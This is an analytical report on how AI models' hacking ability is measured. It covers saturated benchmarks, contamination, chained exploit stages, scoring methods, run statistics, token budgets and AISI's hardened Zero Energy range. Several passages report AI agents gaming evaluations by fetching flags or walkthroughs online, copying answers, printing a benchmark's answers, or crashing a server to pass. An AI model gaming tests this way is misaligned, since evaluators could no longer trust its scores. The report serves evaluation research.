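Risk modellers, AI companies and governments use scores on small tasks to judge how a model would perform in attacks that nobody has tested. This assumes that the model would do about as well on unfamiliar tasks, and that if it can carry out each step of an attack separately, it can also carry them out in sequence. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. For example, a model might have memorised a test's answers but still be good at planning, while another might handle unfamiliar flaws easily but lose track of the attack after five steps.

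### Scores near the ceiling

A test saturates once the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. *CT0* (2026), which presents a small security model, reports that the strongest models solve more than 80% of 33 Cybench challenges with three attempts at each. The developers therefore switched to scoring the challenges' 171 subtasks, with one attempt at each, and the scores spread out again. Their model solved 21.1% of the subtasks, the general model it was built on solved 7.6%, and two models in another series solved 40.9% and 56.1%.

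Test builders cannot always adapt an old test to measure stronger models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning in Stanford University's AI Index that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months. OpenAI dropped two tests from its assessment of Astra because they had saturated: its internal set of CTF tasks and CVE-Bench, a set of known flaws in web applications.

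A test can saturate well below 100% because some of its tasks are faulty. Epoch AI, a research group, found that about 5% of CyberGym's vulnerabilities have descriptions too vague to identify the flaw. It also found that many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, which is partly why the two models looked about equal. Some testers had also used the earlier version of Mythos Preview. Once Epoch AI included newer and harder tests, Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the long-run trend and GPT-5.5 only two or three.

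### Answers the model has already seen

Contamination raises a model's score without improving its skill. A model may have seen a task or its solution in training, or an agent may look up the solution during the test. Using tasks newer than the model rules out exposure in training but not lookup during the test, since somebody may publish a solution before the test.

In November 2025, CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, used a language model to search the logs of its own past tests for cheating, and people then checked the successful cases. GPT-5 had solved Cybench tasks three times by fetching a flag or a walkthrough from the internet, and o3 had done so once. CAISI found no such case for any other model. Cutting off the internet would not have prevented all of the cheating, because agents also found a Cybench flag accidentally left in a configuration file.

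Some agents passed without finding the answer. In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a flaw that sends a server into an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program counted this as a success. CAISI considers successful cheating rare on most of its tests, though it warns that its search may have missed cases. Attempts to cheat are much more common. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat in some runs, and AISI staff read transcripts to keep cheating from inflating the scores they publish.

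Contamination in training is harder to detect, because it leaves no download in the logs. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) looked for it by comparing agents' results on old contest tasks with their results on new ones. They tested three models from 2024 and 2025, each with two agent programs, on 180 tasks from contests held between 2017 and 2023. They then entered the same agents in five contests during 2025, while the tasks were still unpublished. All the agents shared one team account, and a program between them and the contest passed on only the first correct flag for each task. The human contestants' rankings therefore hardly changed, and no agent could see what another had solved.

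With up to three attempts per task, the agents solved an average of 14.4% of the old tasks and 6.3% of the new ones. Memory may not explain the whole gap, because the new tasks may also have been harder. A public rating system for contests gives the two groups broadly similar ratings, but it rates whole contests, not individual tasks. Lee and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations.

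When one of the agent programs was told to use no prior knowledge of the assignment, its success rate on the old tasks fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. That suggests some reliance on remembered solutions, but the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using legitimate background knowledge. Letting the same program search the web raised its average from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 of them by copying a flag. In one run, the agent installed the benchmark's own software package and printed the answer.

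The three models ranked in the same order on the old and new tasks. Lee and colleagues infer that old tasks exaggerate how much a model can do but still rank models correctly. But three models can be ranked in only six ways, so the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. The models' averages on the new tasks were also within about two points of each other.

### ExploitBench and its refreshed version

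The best-known comparison of this kind for a current model involves ExploitBench, the set of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra scored 100% on it. For each flaw, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives the model the vulnerable source code, a short description and the developers' repair, and the model tries to turn the flaw into an attack. A program checks for 16 signs of progress, from running the faulty code to making the engine run code of the attacker's choice.

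OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the scores on this public set and on the company's refreshed set of 20 newer flaws:

| | Public set | Refreshed set (June–August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |

Astra's score fell by 61 points. The sets differ in age, in how OpenAI scored them and probably in difficulty, so the drop is not strong evidence that memory accounted for most of the perfect score.

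On the public set, OpenAI combines the progress from five attempts at each flaw and gives full credit if any attempt runs the attacker's code. Astra's score of 100% therefore means it ran the attacker's code at least once for each of the 41 flaws. For the refreshed set, OpenAI reports how often the model ran its own code, with no partial credit. Since 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, the score cannot be a count of flaws beaten and is presumably an average over repeated attempts.

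The number of attempts could greatly affect the score. If Astra had a 39% chance of succeeding on every flaw in each attempt, its chance of succeeding on a given flaw at least once in five attempts would be 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92%. If it succeeded on the same 39% of flaws every time, its score after five attempts would still be 39%. The score to compare fairly with 100% therefore lies between 39% and 92%. OpenAI has not published the results for each flaw, which would narrow this range.

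The refreshed set is probably harder too. OpenAI warns that some of its 20 flaws may not allow an attacker to run code under the test's conditions, so even a perfect model might not reach 100%. Epoch AI describes the 41 public flaws as known or strongly suspected to allow it. The refreshed test also includes official Chrome releases, while the public one uses the engine outside a full browser. Sol's 5.5% score also depended on a limit of 300 turns per run. With looser limits, Sol scored 11.5%.

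There is still good evidence that memory helped. In one task, Astra recalled a different published flaw. It also scored 100% at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried, as one would expect if it already knew much of the material, though a very capable model might do the same. Lee and Brumley designed their checks to resist copying by changing memory addresses and other details each time. In their tests, 429 submissions contained fixed addresses, and none earned credit for them. Changing these details stops a model from pasting in an old exploit, but the model can still use what it remembers about how the exploit worked.

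Results from two of OpenAI's other tests suggest that difficulty matters at least as much as novelty. In SRE-Bench, a model has to work out how a compiled program functions without seeing its source code. The test uses 262 versions of 19 privately written programs, which should be new to any model, and OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% at the first attempt. On ExploitGym, whose flaws are public, it solved only 42.4%. According to Epoch AI, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 60% to 70% of its tasks can be solved. If so, Astra solved only 61% to 71% of the solvable tasks, even though it could have seen the flaws before.

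Astra's lead over Sol is more reliable than either model's absolute score, because Astra did better on the public set, the refreshed set and SRE-Bench. Its 39.0% on recent flaws is more than three times Sol's score even with the looser limits.

### What happens to a 95% success rate over 32 steps

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of succeeding at each step of a 32-step attack, the length of the one in AISI's range The Last Ones. If the steps are independent and the model gets one try at each, it completes the attack with probability 0.95³², or 19%. If it can retry each failed step once, its chance of success at each step rises to 1 − 0.05², or 99.75%, and its chance of completing the attack to 92%.

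| Success at each step | All 32 steps, no retries | All 32 steps, one retry each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

If a model's success rate on each step rises from 95% to 99%, a 32-step attack without retries goes from usually failing to usually working. On a benchmark of single steps, the same improvement would look minor, and with a few dozen tasks it would be within the margin of error. The table also shows that a model's ability to recover from mistakes can matter more than how rarely it makes them.

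A retry helps only if the agent notices that it has failed and the failure hasn't damaged anything the agent needs. If an agent with a 95% success rate notices only half of its failures, its chance of completing the attack falls from 92% to 43%. If it notices every failure, but one in five locks it out permanently, perhaps because it guessed a password too many times, the chance is 68%. Small tests rarely measure either problem, because each run starts from a clean machine and ends with a clear pass or fail.

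Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose that 30 of the 32 steps always work and the other two work 20% of the time. The average success rate per step is still 95%, but the chance of completing the attack is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. A tester who knows only the average cannot tell this attack from one with 32 equally easy steps.

Dependence between steps can also make the formula too pessimistic. An agent might understand a network's layout in 95% of runs and complete every step, but misread it in the other 5% and complete none. Each step would then have a 95% success rate, and so would the whole attack. Something similar happens when an agent finds a password early that makes several later steps easy.

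Alternative routes also help. With two separate 32-step routes to the goal, each at 95% per step, the agent's chance of completing at least one rises from 19% to 35%. If the routes cross at the halfway point, so that the agent can start on one and finish on the other, it rises to 47%. Extra computing probably helps partly by allowing more of these detours and retries. AISI's researchers found that raising the token limit on its ranges from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

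Estimates based on time horizons have the same problem. If a model has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, and an eight-hour attack is like eight such tasks in a row, the model should complete the attack 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, of the time. The curve that testers commonly fit to time-horizon data gives 11% for the same model and duration if its steepness parameter equals 1. AISI says its tasks are too short to show how sharply reliability falls as tasks get longer, so its data don't indicate which estimate is closer.

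### Where real chains break

ExploitBench also shows how far models get through an actual chain of steps, because each stage of an exploit makes the next one possible. V8 confines much of its data to a sandbox, a walled-off region of memory, and an attacker has to gain some control inside it before getting out. Lee and Brumley gave each model three attempts at each of the 41 flaws, with up to 300 turns per attempt. The table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each stage.

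| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Run the faulty code | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 27 | 37 |
| Gain some control inside the sandbox | 13 | 35 |
| Reach beyond the sandbox | 2 | 21 |
| Redirect the program | 1 | 18 |
| Run the attacker's code | 0 | 18 |

After triggering a flaw, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox 48% of the time, but from there it got outside the sandbox only 15% of the time. A tester who saw only its results on the early stages would not have expected that drop. A test that stopped when the model triggered the flaw, as CyberGym's does, would have scored the models at 27 and 37, while their scores for the complete exploit were 0 and 18.

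The ranking of models can also change between earlier and later stages of an attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control inside the sandbox for 16 flaws, slightly more than GPT-5.5, but never escaped it. Lee and Brumley do not think the models simply ran out of turns, because the number of turns left when they stalled varied widely.

On networks, a chain of exploits can fail even when each exploit works on its own. *RangeFactory* gives two reasons. One exploit may not provide what the next one needs, for example, when it lets the attacker read files but the next step requires running commands. The next exploit may also fail from the attacker's new position, because a firewall blocks the connection it relies on or the captured machine lacks a tool.

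To build the ranges, AI agents first carried out 239 exploits separately and recorded what each one required and provided. A program then examined 23,789 proposed combinations and rejected 92% of them because the exploits did not fit together. For the remaining 1,840 ranges, an agent with working instructions for every exploit tried to carry out the whole attack, and it succeeded on 62.4%. It failed on the rest even though every exploit had worked separately and the program had removed the conflicts it could detect. Some of these failures may reflect the agent's limit of 300 turns and one hour rather than an impossible chain.

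The finished benchmark includes only the ranges that worked. Each attack passes through three vulnerable machines in sequence. Among runs that captured the first machine, between 24.5% and 47.0% failed to complete the rest of the attack. If the two remaining machines were equally hard and independent, the agents would have succeeded on each roughly 73% to 87% of the time. An agent with that success rate would do respectably on a single task but have little chance of completing a longer chain.

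### The same two models on three kinds of test

Irregular ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on its small "atomic" tasks, on the multi-stage scenarios of CyScenarioBench and on the real products in FrontierCyber. Irregular reports these results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
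| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

A tester with only the atomic network tasks would have seen a rise of six points and might have concluded that the models were nearly equal. Six points was the largest rise possible, because Sol had already reached 94%. On the longer scenarios, Astra's success rate more than doubled, and on real products it solved two and a half times as many challenges. (A third group of atomic tasks, on avoiding detection, showed almost no change, at 51% and 52%.)

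The chain formula shows how a small difference in the success rate per step could produce a large difference in scenario scores. A model with a 94% success rate per step would complete 21 independent steps 27% of the time, which matches Sol's score on CyScenarioBench. Astra completed 59% of the scenarios, although by the same formula its 100% on the atomic test would imply that it completes all of them. A success rate of 97.5% per step would be enough to produce the 59%, and a model with that rate would pass 20 atomic attempts in a row about 60% of the time. The atomic test is too small and too easy to distinguish 97.5% from 100%. The number 21 is only an illustration, since the scenarios do not consist of equal steps, and some of Astra's failures may have come from poor planning rather than from failed steps.

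FrontierCyber's tasks are longer than the atomic tasks, and its targets also have no planted weaknesses, so Irregular's results cannot separate the effect of longer attacks from that of unfamiliar ones. The success rate rose most on challenges that Irregular had predicted would be easy, from 14% to 63%. It rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top difficulty band. Sol did no better on the easy challenges than on the hard ones, so the predicted difficulty did not match that model's results.

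CyScenarioBench has only ten scenarios, so its averages are imprecise. According to OpenAI, Astra solved nine of them at least once and Sol solved six. Astra also scored higher than Sol on FrontierCyber, and Sol scored well below the maximum on both tests.

Other models show the same mismatch. Epoch AI judges that Mythos Preview essentially saturated Cybench and CyberGym, yet the model completed only 29.2% of its CyScenarioBench runs. Its successor, Mythos 5, completed 36.7%.

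### Correlations across many models

No published study appears to have correlated models' scores on small hacking tasks with their success in long attacks, which would require both kinds of score for many models. Irregular's comparison covers only two models. The university test found a large gap between two agents with nearly equal Cybench scores, but it ran each agent only once.

Epoch AI compared how 15 AI benchmarks in various subjects ranked the models tested on them. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same subject and 0.68 for pairs in different subjects, where 1 means that two benchmarks put models in exactly the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The correlation across subjects gives some reason to expect that a model's score on small hacking tasks will help predict its rank on long ones.

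These figures probably overstate how useful such a prediction would be. Epoch AI notes that many of the correlations rest on few models and depend on how wide a range of models a benchmark covers. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, so their scores on two tasks can correlate even if the tasks require different skills. A company deciding whether to release a model usually wants to compare it with one a few months older, and the correlation could be far weaker across so narrow a range. A high rank correlation also doesn't show how large the differences between models are. Astra ranks above Sol on all the tests in the table, but nobody could have predicted from the atomic tasks that it would have more than twice as many successes on FrontierCyber.

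Epoch AI's index of hacking ability combines about fifteen benchmarks, including CTF tasks, AISI's two ranges and CyScenarioBench, into one score per model. Epoch AI does not report how closely results on small tasks agree with results on ranges, and its single scale rests on the assumption that both largely measure the same ability.

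## Whether a realistic test can be scored and repeated

A program can score a small test by checking for one string. On a company network, an agent may take a route nobody planned, stop halfway or break the server it was attacking, and the tester has to decide how to score each outcome. The same agent may also do something quite different if the tester runs it again.

### Flags, milestones and expected commands

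A flag requires less knowledge of the attack route than the other usual scoring methods. The test's author only has to know where the attack should end, so Irregular can use flags on real products that nobody knows how to break into. But a captured flag is evidence of a particular skill only if the author knows the possible routes to it and has blocked the easy ones. A program that checks only the flag cannot distinguish a flag captured by attacking from one copied from a walkthrough, and AISI found that every model it examined tried to cheat in some runs.

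AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that two models with similar pass rates may behave differently during the test. For example, one may be more prone to disruptive actions. Scoring by a single flag also gives no credit for an unfinished attack, however far the agent got.

Milestones give partial credit for intermediate results, such as control of a certain server. Some testers also write down the commands they expect a successful attacker to run, which they call golden steps. Happe and Cito describe how AutoPenBench, a set of 33 tasks, uses both. A language model compares the agent's log with the expected commands and milestones, and people check the matches.

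Lists of commands go out of date. If a list includes only cme, a command for attacking Windows networks, an agent that runs the tool's newer version, nxc, may get no credit for a step it completed. Newer models are more likely to have learned the newer command, so an old list could make them look worse than older ones.

Happe and Cito therefore recommend defining each sub-task by its result rather than by the tool the agent uses. But a fixed sequence of sub-tasks is still based on one route. Suppose the planned attack passes through a web server, a file server and an administrator's account to a payroll database. An agent that finds the administrator's password on the web server can skip the file server. It reaches the database sooner than planned but completes only three of the four sub-tasks.

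Happe and Cito suggest a more flexible scheme, which would state what each sub-task requires and which others it makes possible. In CyScenarioBench, Irregular records such preconditions and dependencies in attack trees. A tester could then give full credit for any complete path through the tree, but an agent may still find a route that its author missed.

### Counting without a total

Partial credit is harder to give when nobody knows how many weaknesses a network contains. Happe and Cito met this problem when they tested agents on GOAD, a simulated company network with thirty user accounts but no complete list of attack paths.

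Suppose an agent takes over six of the thirty accounts on a network. The tester can report that it compromised 20% of the accounts, but not what share of the network's weaknesses it found (the coverage rate). One reused password might have opened all six accounts, or each might have needed a different attack. Even if the log shows that the agent used four weaknesses, the tester can't calculate the coverage rate without knowing the total, which could be ten or forty.

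An incomplete list of vulnerabilities that looks complete can mislead a tester more than having no list. PenHeal's developers tested their agent, which finds and repairs vulnerabilities, on a training machine called Metasploitable2 and counted ten vulnerabilities there. Happe and Cito point out that published walkthroughs include further kinds of attack, so a coverage rate based on those ten would be too high. The list in *AgentCyberRange* is also incomplete. Agents tested on the benchmark found valid vulnerabilities beyond the 110 listed, including a zero-day in the program ComfyUI, and a success rate calculated over the 110 cannot include them.

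Ho tried list-based scoring in a small Stanford student project, *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*. Four models each spent thirty minutes attacking a simulated business website with 11 listed weaknesses and a simulated water-treatment plant with 10. A language model matched their reports to the lists, but it often split one report into several findings, which made the share of correct findings unreliable.

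Ho also measured the damage the agents did. Every 20 seconds, a program checked whether the service still worked for an ordinary user and, at the plant, whether chemical levels were safe. Claude Haiku found eight of the plant's ten weaknesses, the most of any model, but the plant passed only 17% of the checks during that run. A score based only on findings would have rated this the best attack, but a professional who did the same to a client's plant would have failed badly. Such side effects are easier to score than coverage because the tester only has to know how the service should behave.

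### How guiding questions change a test

Cybench has an optional mode that breaks each task into questions, the last of which always asks for the flag. In Zhang and colleagues' example of the website with a one-time password, the agent has to name the file that contains the login details, then the file that contains the flaw, the programming operator that causes it, and the type of value that gets past the check, before it is asked for the flag. It gets one answer per question and moves on even if the answer is wrong.

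In one run, GPT-4o failed to name the file with the flaw, but the next question contained the file's name. It answered that question and the rest correctly and submitted the flag. It scored four out of five on the questions and full marks for the flag.

The questions therefore help the agent as well as record its progress. The agent learns from them which files matter and in what order to work. It may also get more turns. An agent had 15 turns for the whole task without questions and five turns per question with them, which came to 25 for the password task.

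Zhang and colleagues reported three scores for each model, and a different model led on each. These are their 2024 results for the three leaders, with one attempt per task:

| Model | Flags without questions | Flags with questions | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |

In each of the two flag columns, the models differ by at most three of the 40 tasks, so the differences may be luck. But o1-preview answered nearly half the questions and captured only a tenth of the flags, which suggests that recognising the parts of an attack is much easier than carrying it out. When given the questions, GPT-4o also solved a task that had taken the first human team 52 minutes, whereas no model in the unguided tests solved one that had taken more than 11 minutes.

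A guided score shows whether a model can follow a plan, but it is a poor substitute for an unguided score on a network, where finding the plan is much of the work. Testers can avoid this problem by hiding the milestones from the agent or by testing with and without help as separate conditions. *AgentCyberRange* reports scores for both conditions. GPT-5.5's success rate on web applications rose from 16.1% to 33.0% when it was told which web addresses were vulnerable and what kind of flaw each had.

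### Three successes in ten runs

Even a perfect scoring rule gives different results when the tester repeats the run. In May 2026, AISI reported that the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The usual way to express the uncertainty in such small numbers is the Wilson interval. For a share p of successes in n independent runs, its limits are

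(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The simpler standard-error formula for a suite of tasks works badly here. After no successes in ten runs, it gives an error of zero, as if the tester had proved that the model could never succeed. The Wilson interval gives more sensible limits:

| Successes in 10 runs | 95% interval for the true success rate |
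|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 28% |
| 2 | 6% to 51% |
| 3 | 11% to 60% |
| 6 | 31% to 83% |

The intervals for three and six successes overlap from 31% to 60%, so these results cannot reliably rank the two models. A difference of one success is even weaker evidence, because the intervals for two and three successes overlap almost completely. Two models with the same true success rate of 25% would differ by at least one success in about four out of five such comparisons.

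Getting a reliable ranking would take far more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 20% and 30% at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 290 runs of each model. At $85 per run, AISI's approximate cost for 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6, those runs would cost about $25,000 per model. Detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 60% takes only about 40 runs of each model, so testers can use ranges to detect large improvements at a reasonable cost.

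Happe and Cito recommend at least five runs per model, a figure they took from the average in the papers they reviewed. Five runs may be enough when a suite has a hundred tasks, but on a single network, a model that fails all five could still have a true success rate of up to 43%.

Some testers report only whether a model succeeded at least once in several runs, which makes an unreliable model look much like a reliable one. This score may suit testers worried about attackers who can try many times, but they should report it next to the success rate for a single run.

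The average number of completed steps uses more of the information in each run than whether it finished. In April, AISI reported that the earlier version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten runs, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. With ten runs each, the difference in completions could easily be luck, but the six-step gap may not be. If the standard deviation across runs is five steps, the gap is 2.7 times its standard error and probably real. If it is eight steps, the ratio is only 1.7 and the gap could be chance. AISI's chart shows the lowest and highest run for each model, but this range tends to widen with more runs, which makes it hard to compare models that had ten long runs with those that had five.

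Averages also count every step equally, although the later steps of The Last Ones take a human expert longer. They also hide differences between runs. An agent that always stops after 16 steps has the same average as one that completes all 32 in half its runs and none in the rest, but only the second can take over the network. Testers therefore need to report completions, averages and the individual runs.

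More runs on one network cannot show how a model would do on another. In Ho's project, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of the 11 weaknesses on the website but only 2 of the 10 at the water plant. Claude Haiku found 7 on the website and 8 at the water plant, so their ranking reversed. Ho analysed the models' safety scores in the same way and attributed 22% of the variation to models doing better in one scenario than the other. However, each model ran only once in each scenario, so that share also includes chance.

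### The token budget is part of the test

An agent's score also depends on how many tokens the tester lets it use. In its March 2026 study, AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, with no plateau. The limit mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. At 10 million tokens, eighteen months of progress raised the average on The Last Ones by about eight steps, from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. In AISI's April results, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with up to 100 million tokens, about six more than it had at 10 million.

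*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) qualified the finding that there was no plateau. Three of the five models examined on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps, which probably left it little room to improve.

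By their definition, a model has levelled off if its score rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. Each model had five runs, so one extra step in one run raises its average score by 0.6 points. Over a doubling, that is a rate of 2.1 points per tenfold increase. A model therefore counts as levelled off only if none of its five runs completed another step between 50 and 100 million tokens. With so few runs, a sixth might have changed the result.

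Small token budgets understate an agent's ability most on long tasks, because those are the first on which it runs out of tokens. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task and millions on a one-hour task.

The token budget even affects estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI estimated that the best models of mid-2026 could complete tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks 14 hours long at the same success rate with 50 million. Over the preceding year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. Two testers with the same tasks and models could therefore disagree about the pace of progress just because they chose different token limits.

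The result also depends on how the tester divides the tokens. A budget of 100 million tokens allows one long run or ten runs of 10 million each. No model in AISI's tests finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million, so the ten short runs would probably all fail on it. But several short runs may work better on tasks that need only a lucky first idea.

METR (2026) argues that a raw score is fine when extra spending hardly changes it, but that otherwise the measure has to take spending into account. Irregular proposes one such measure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten attempts at $20 each produce one success, for a cost of $200 per success. If spending $60 on each attempt produces four successes, the cost per success falls to $150. If spending $100 on each still produces only four, it rises to $250, because the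 extra money went to attempts that would have failed anyway. The lowest cost per success shows what an attack might cost, but a government worried about wealthy attackers would also want to know whether still larger budgets produce new successes.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results as a curve over a range of budgets and comparing models at equal budgets. A tester who records when the agent completes each step can get the results for smaller budgets from one long run, so the curve need not take more tokens than a single run at the largest budget. This works only if the agent does not adjust its pace to the budget. The tester also has to report other settings that affect how well the agent uses the extra tokens, such as how it summarises its earlier work when its memory fills up.

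### Private tests and partial remedies

Other researchers can repeat a test only if it is shared with them, but its answers may then end up in training data. Irregular keeps its atomic tasks private and designs them to avoid overlap with public challenges. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* argues that this gives models less chance to rely on memorised patterns and often produces a cleaner signal than public tests.

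However, outsiders have to trust the score of a private test. They cannot look for broken tasks, as Epoch AI did when it found vague descriptions in CyberGym, or check whether an agent took a shortcut that the authors missed. A private test is also not completely secret. To test a model that runs on a company's servers, the tester has to send the tasks to that company and trust it not to train on them.

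Outsiders can't rerun private tests, but agreement between separate ones can partly make up for this. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI and Irregular each ran their own private tasks with unusually large token budgets, and both found that newer models gained more from the extra tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A fault in one set of tasks is unlikely to explain the same pattern in the other. But the two groups worked together and gave their agents similar ways of managing memory, so they could still have made the same mistake in method.

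Happe and Cito propose two ways to make public tests last longer. One is to give every copy of a test its own usernames, machine names, passwords and file paths. A model that has memorized the password from a walkthrough then can't use it, though it may still have memorized where to look and which attack to use. Random changes can also alter the difficulty. If the attack depends on guessing a password from a common word list, replacing that password with random letters makes the attack impossible, so the test's author has to pick the new password from the same list.

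The other proposal is a canary, a unique string that the author puts in the test and its documentation. If the string turns up in a training set, the test has probably leaked. A canary does not prevent leaks, and only someone who can search the training data can reliably check for the string. It also misses a walkthrough that explains the solution without copying the string.

Generating new variants of a test changes more than the names in it. *RangeFactory*, for example, places each of its attack chains in four different networks. If developers published a program that generates such variants, other researchers could create new networks after a model's release, which the model could not have seen. But the variants may differ in difficulty, so a fair comparison requires testing all models on the same ones. Each attack chain in *RangeFactory* also stays the same across its four networks, so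 a model that remembers the chain keeps most of its advantage.

Open ranges such as *AgentCyberRange* address secrecy most directly. Publishing a range makes the set-up reproducible, but not necessarily the score, because the same agent's results on *AgentCyberRange* varied across three runs. The public files will also probably end up in future models' training data. An evaluator could reduce this problem by using a range privately at first and publishing it after building a replacement, so that others could at least check the old results.

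Better statistics can reduce the number of repeat runs needed. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues recommend sequential testing, which means checking the results during the experiment and stopping when there is enough evidence. The stopping rule has to allow for the repeated checks. If there is no real difference, a tester who looks five times and stops at the first result that passes the ordinary 5% test will still find one about 14% of the time.

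AISI has released a free tool of this kind called optstop. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the tool stops repeating a task, or a whole group of tasks, once the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It calls for more data when the estimated rate is below 1%, because one rare success may be what the tester most needs to know about. In an example in the accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*, with 200 tasks repeated ten times each, optstop removed 57% to 97% of the 2,000 planned runs without changing the overall conclusions.

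Those experiments used public benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and writing, not cyber ranges. AISI acknowledges that the savings are smaller when a tester plans fewer runs, though each run saved may be worth more. If a model finishes a range 30% of the time, estimating that rate to within ten percentage points takes about 80 runs, so a tester who can do only ten will usually need all of them.

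## Whether success in a simulated network carries over to a defended one

Many companies employ people to watch for intruders and remove them. The ranges AISI reported on in April 2026 had no such defenders, and a model lost no points for actions that would have set off an alarm. Before applying a range score to a real company, a tester has to work out whether differences like these make the score too high or too low.

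Tests in a simulated network that nobody is monitoring clearly overstate how well an agent would do against a defended one. The agent can scan every machine, try thousands of passwords and repeat a failed attack all night. It also has no reason to be careful, so the tester can't tell whether it would be careful if someone were watching.

Other simplifications make the score too low. A company with thousands of employees has people who fall for tricks, contractors' accounts that nobody closed, and old servers that nobody updates. A range has none of these unless its designers add them, so the attacker has fewer ways in. Testers also stop runs at a token limit and may write only one set of instructions, while a patient criminal can keep spending money and try other approaches.

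The error also depends on the target company. A small firm with no security staff is undefended, much like the range, and its neglected machines may make it easier to attack, so the score can understate an agent's chances there. A bank with a security team on duty day and night might catch an agent that finishes the same range every time, in which case the score overstates the agent's chances.

### Zero Energy

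In December 2026, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* reported results from a much better protected range, Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The designers worked out which attacks such a company should expect, a practice called threat modelling, and did not deliberately include a route to the goal.

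According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI built the network with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The Windows computers belong to three separately managed groups, for office work, administration and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive tasks. The machines sign or encrypt their traffic and run software meant to block malicious activity.

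Each model started on an attack machine connected to the network, with no login details for the company's Windows systems and no internet access. AISI told it only its goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research group's Windows systems and prove it by recovering the scrambled password of their main administrator account.

As with many FrontierCyber challenges, nobody could be sure beforehand that the goal was achievable, so a failure by every model would have been hard to interpret. One model's success showed that the goal was achievable, which made another model's failures informative too.

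AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Headlines gave the time of its fastest run, 5 hours and 18 minutes at an estimated cost of $50, but a typical run took about three times as long. Some news reports also compared those five hours with the five months spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one, and doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

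According to AISI, both Astra models treated the network as a research problem. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on cryptography and the internals of network protocols and operating systems. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. The range itself may partly explain the new behavior, since a model that can follow a planted path with known techniques has little need for research, although Sol faced the same network and never got through.

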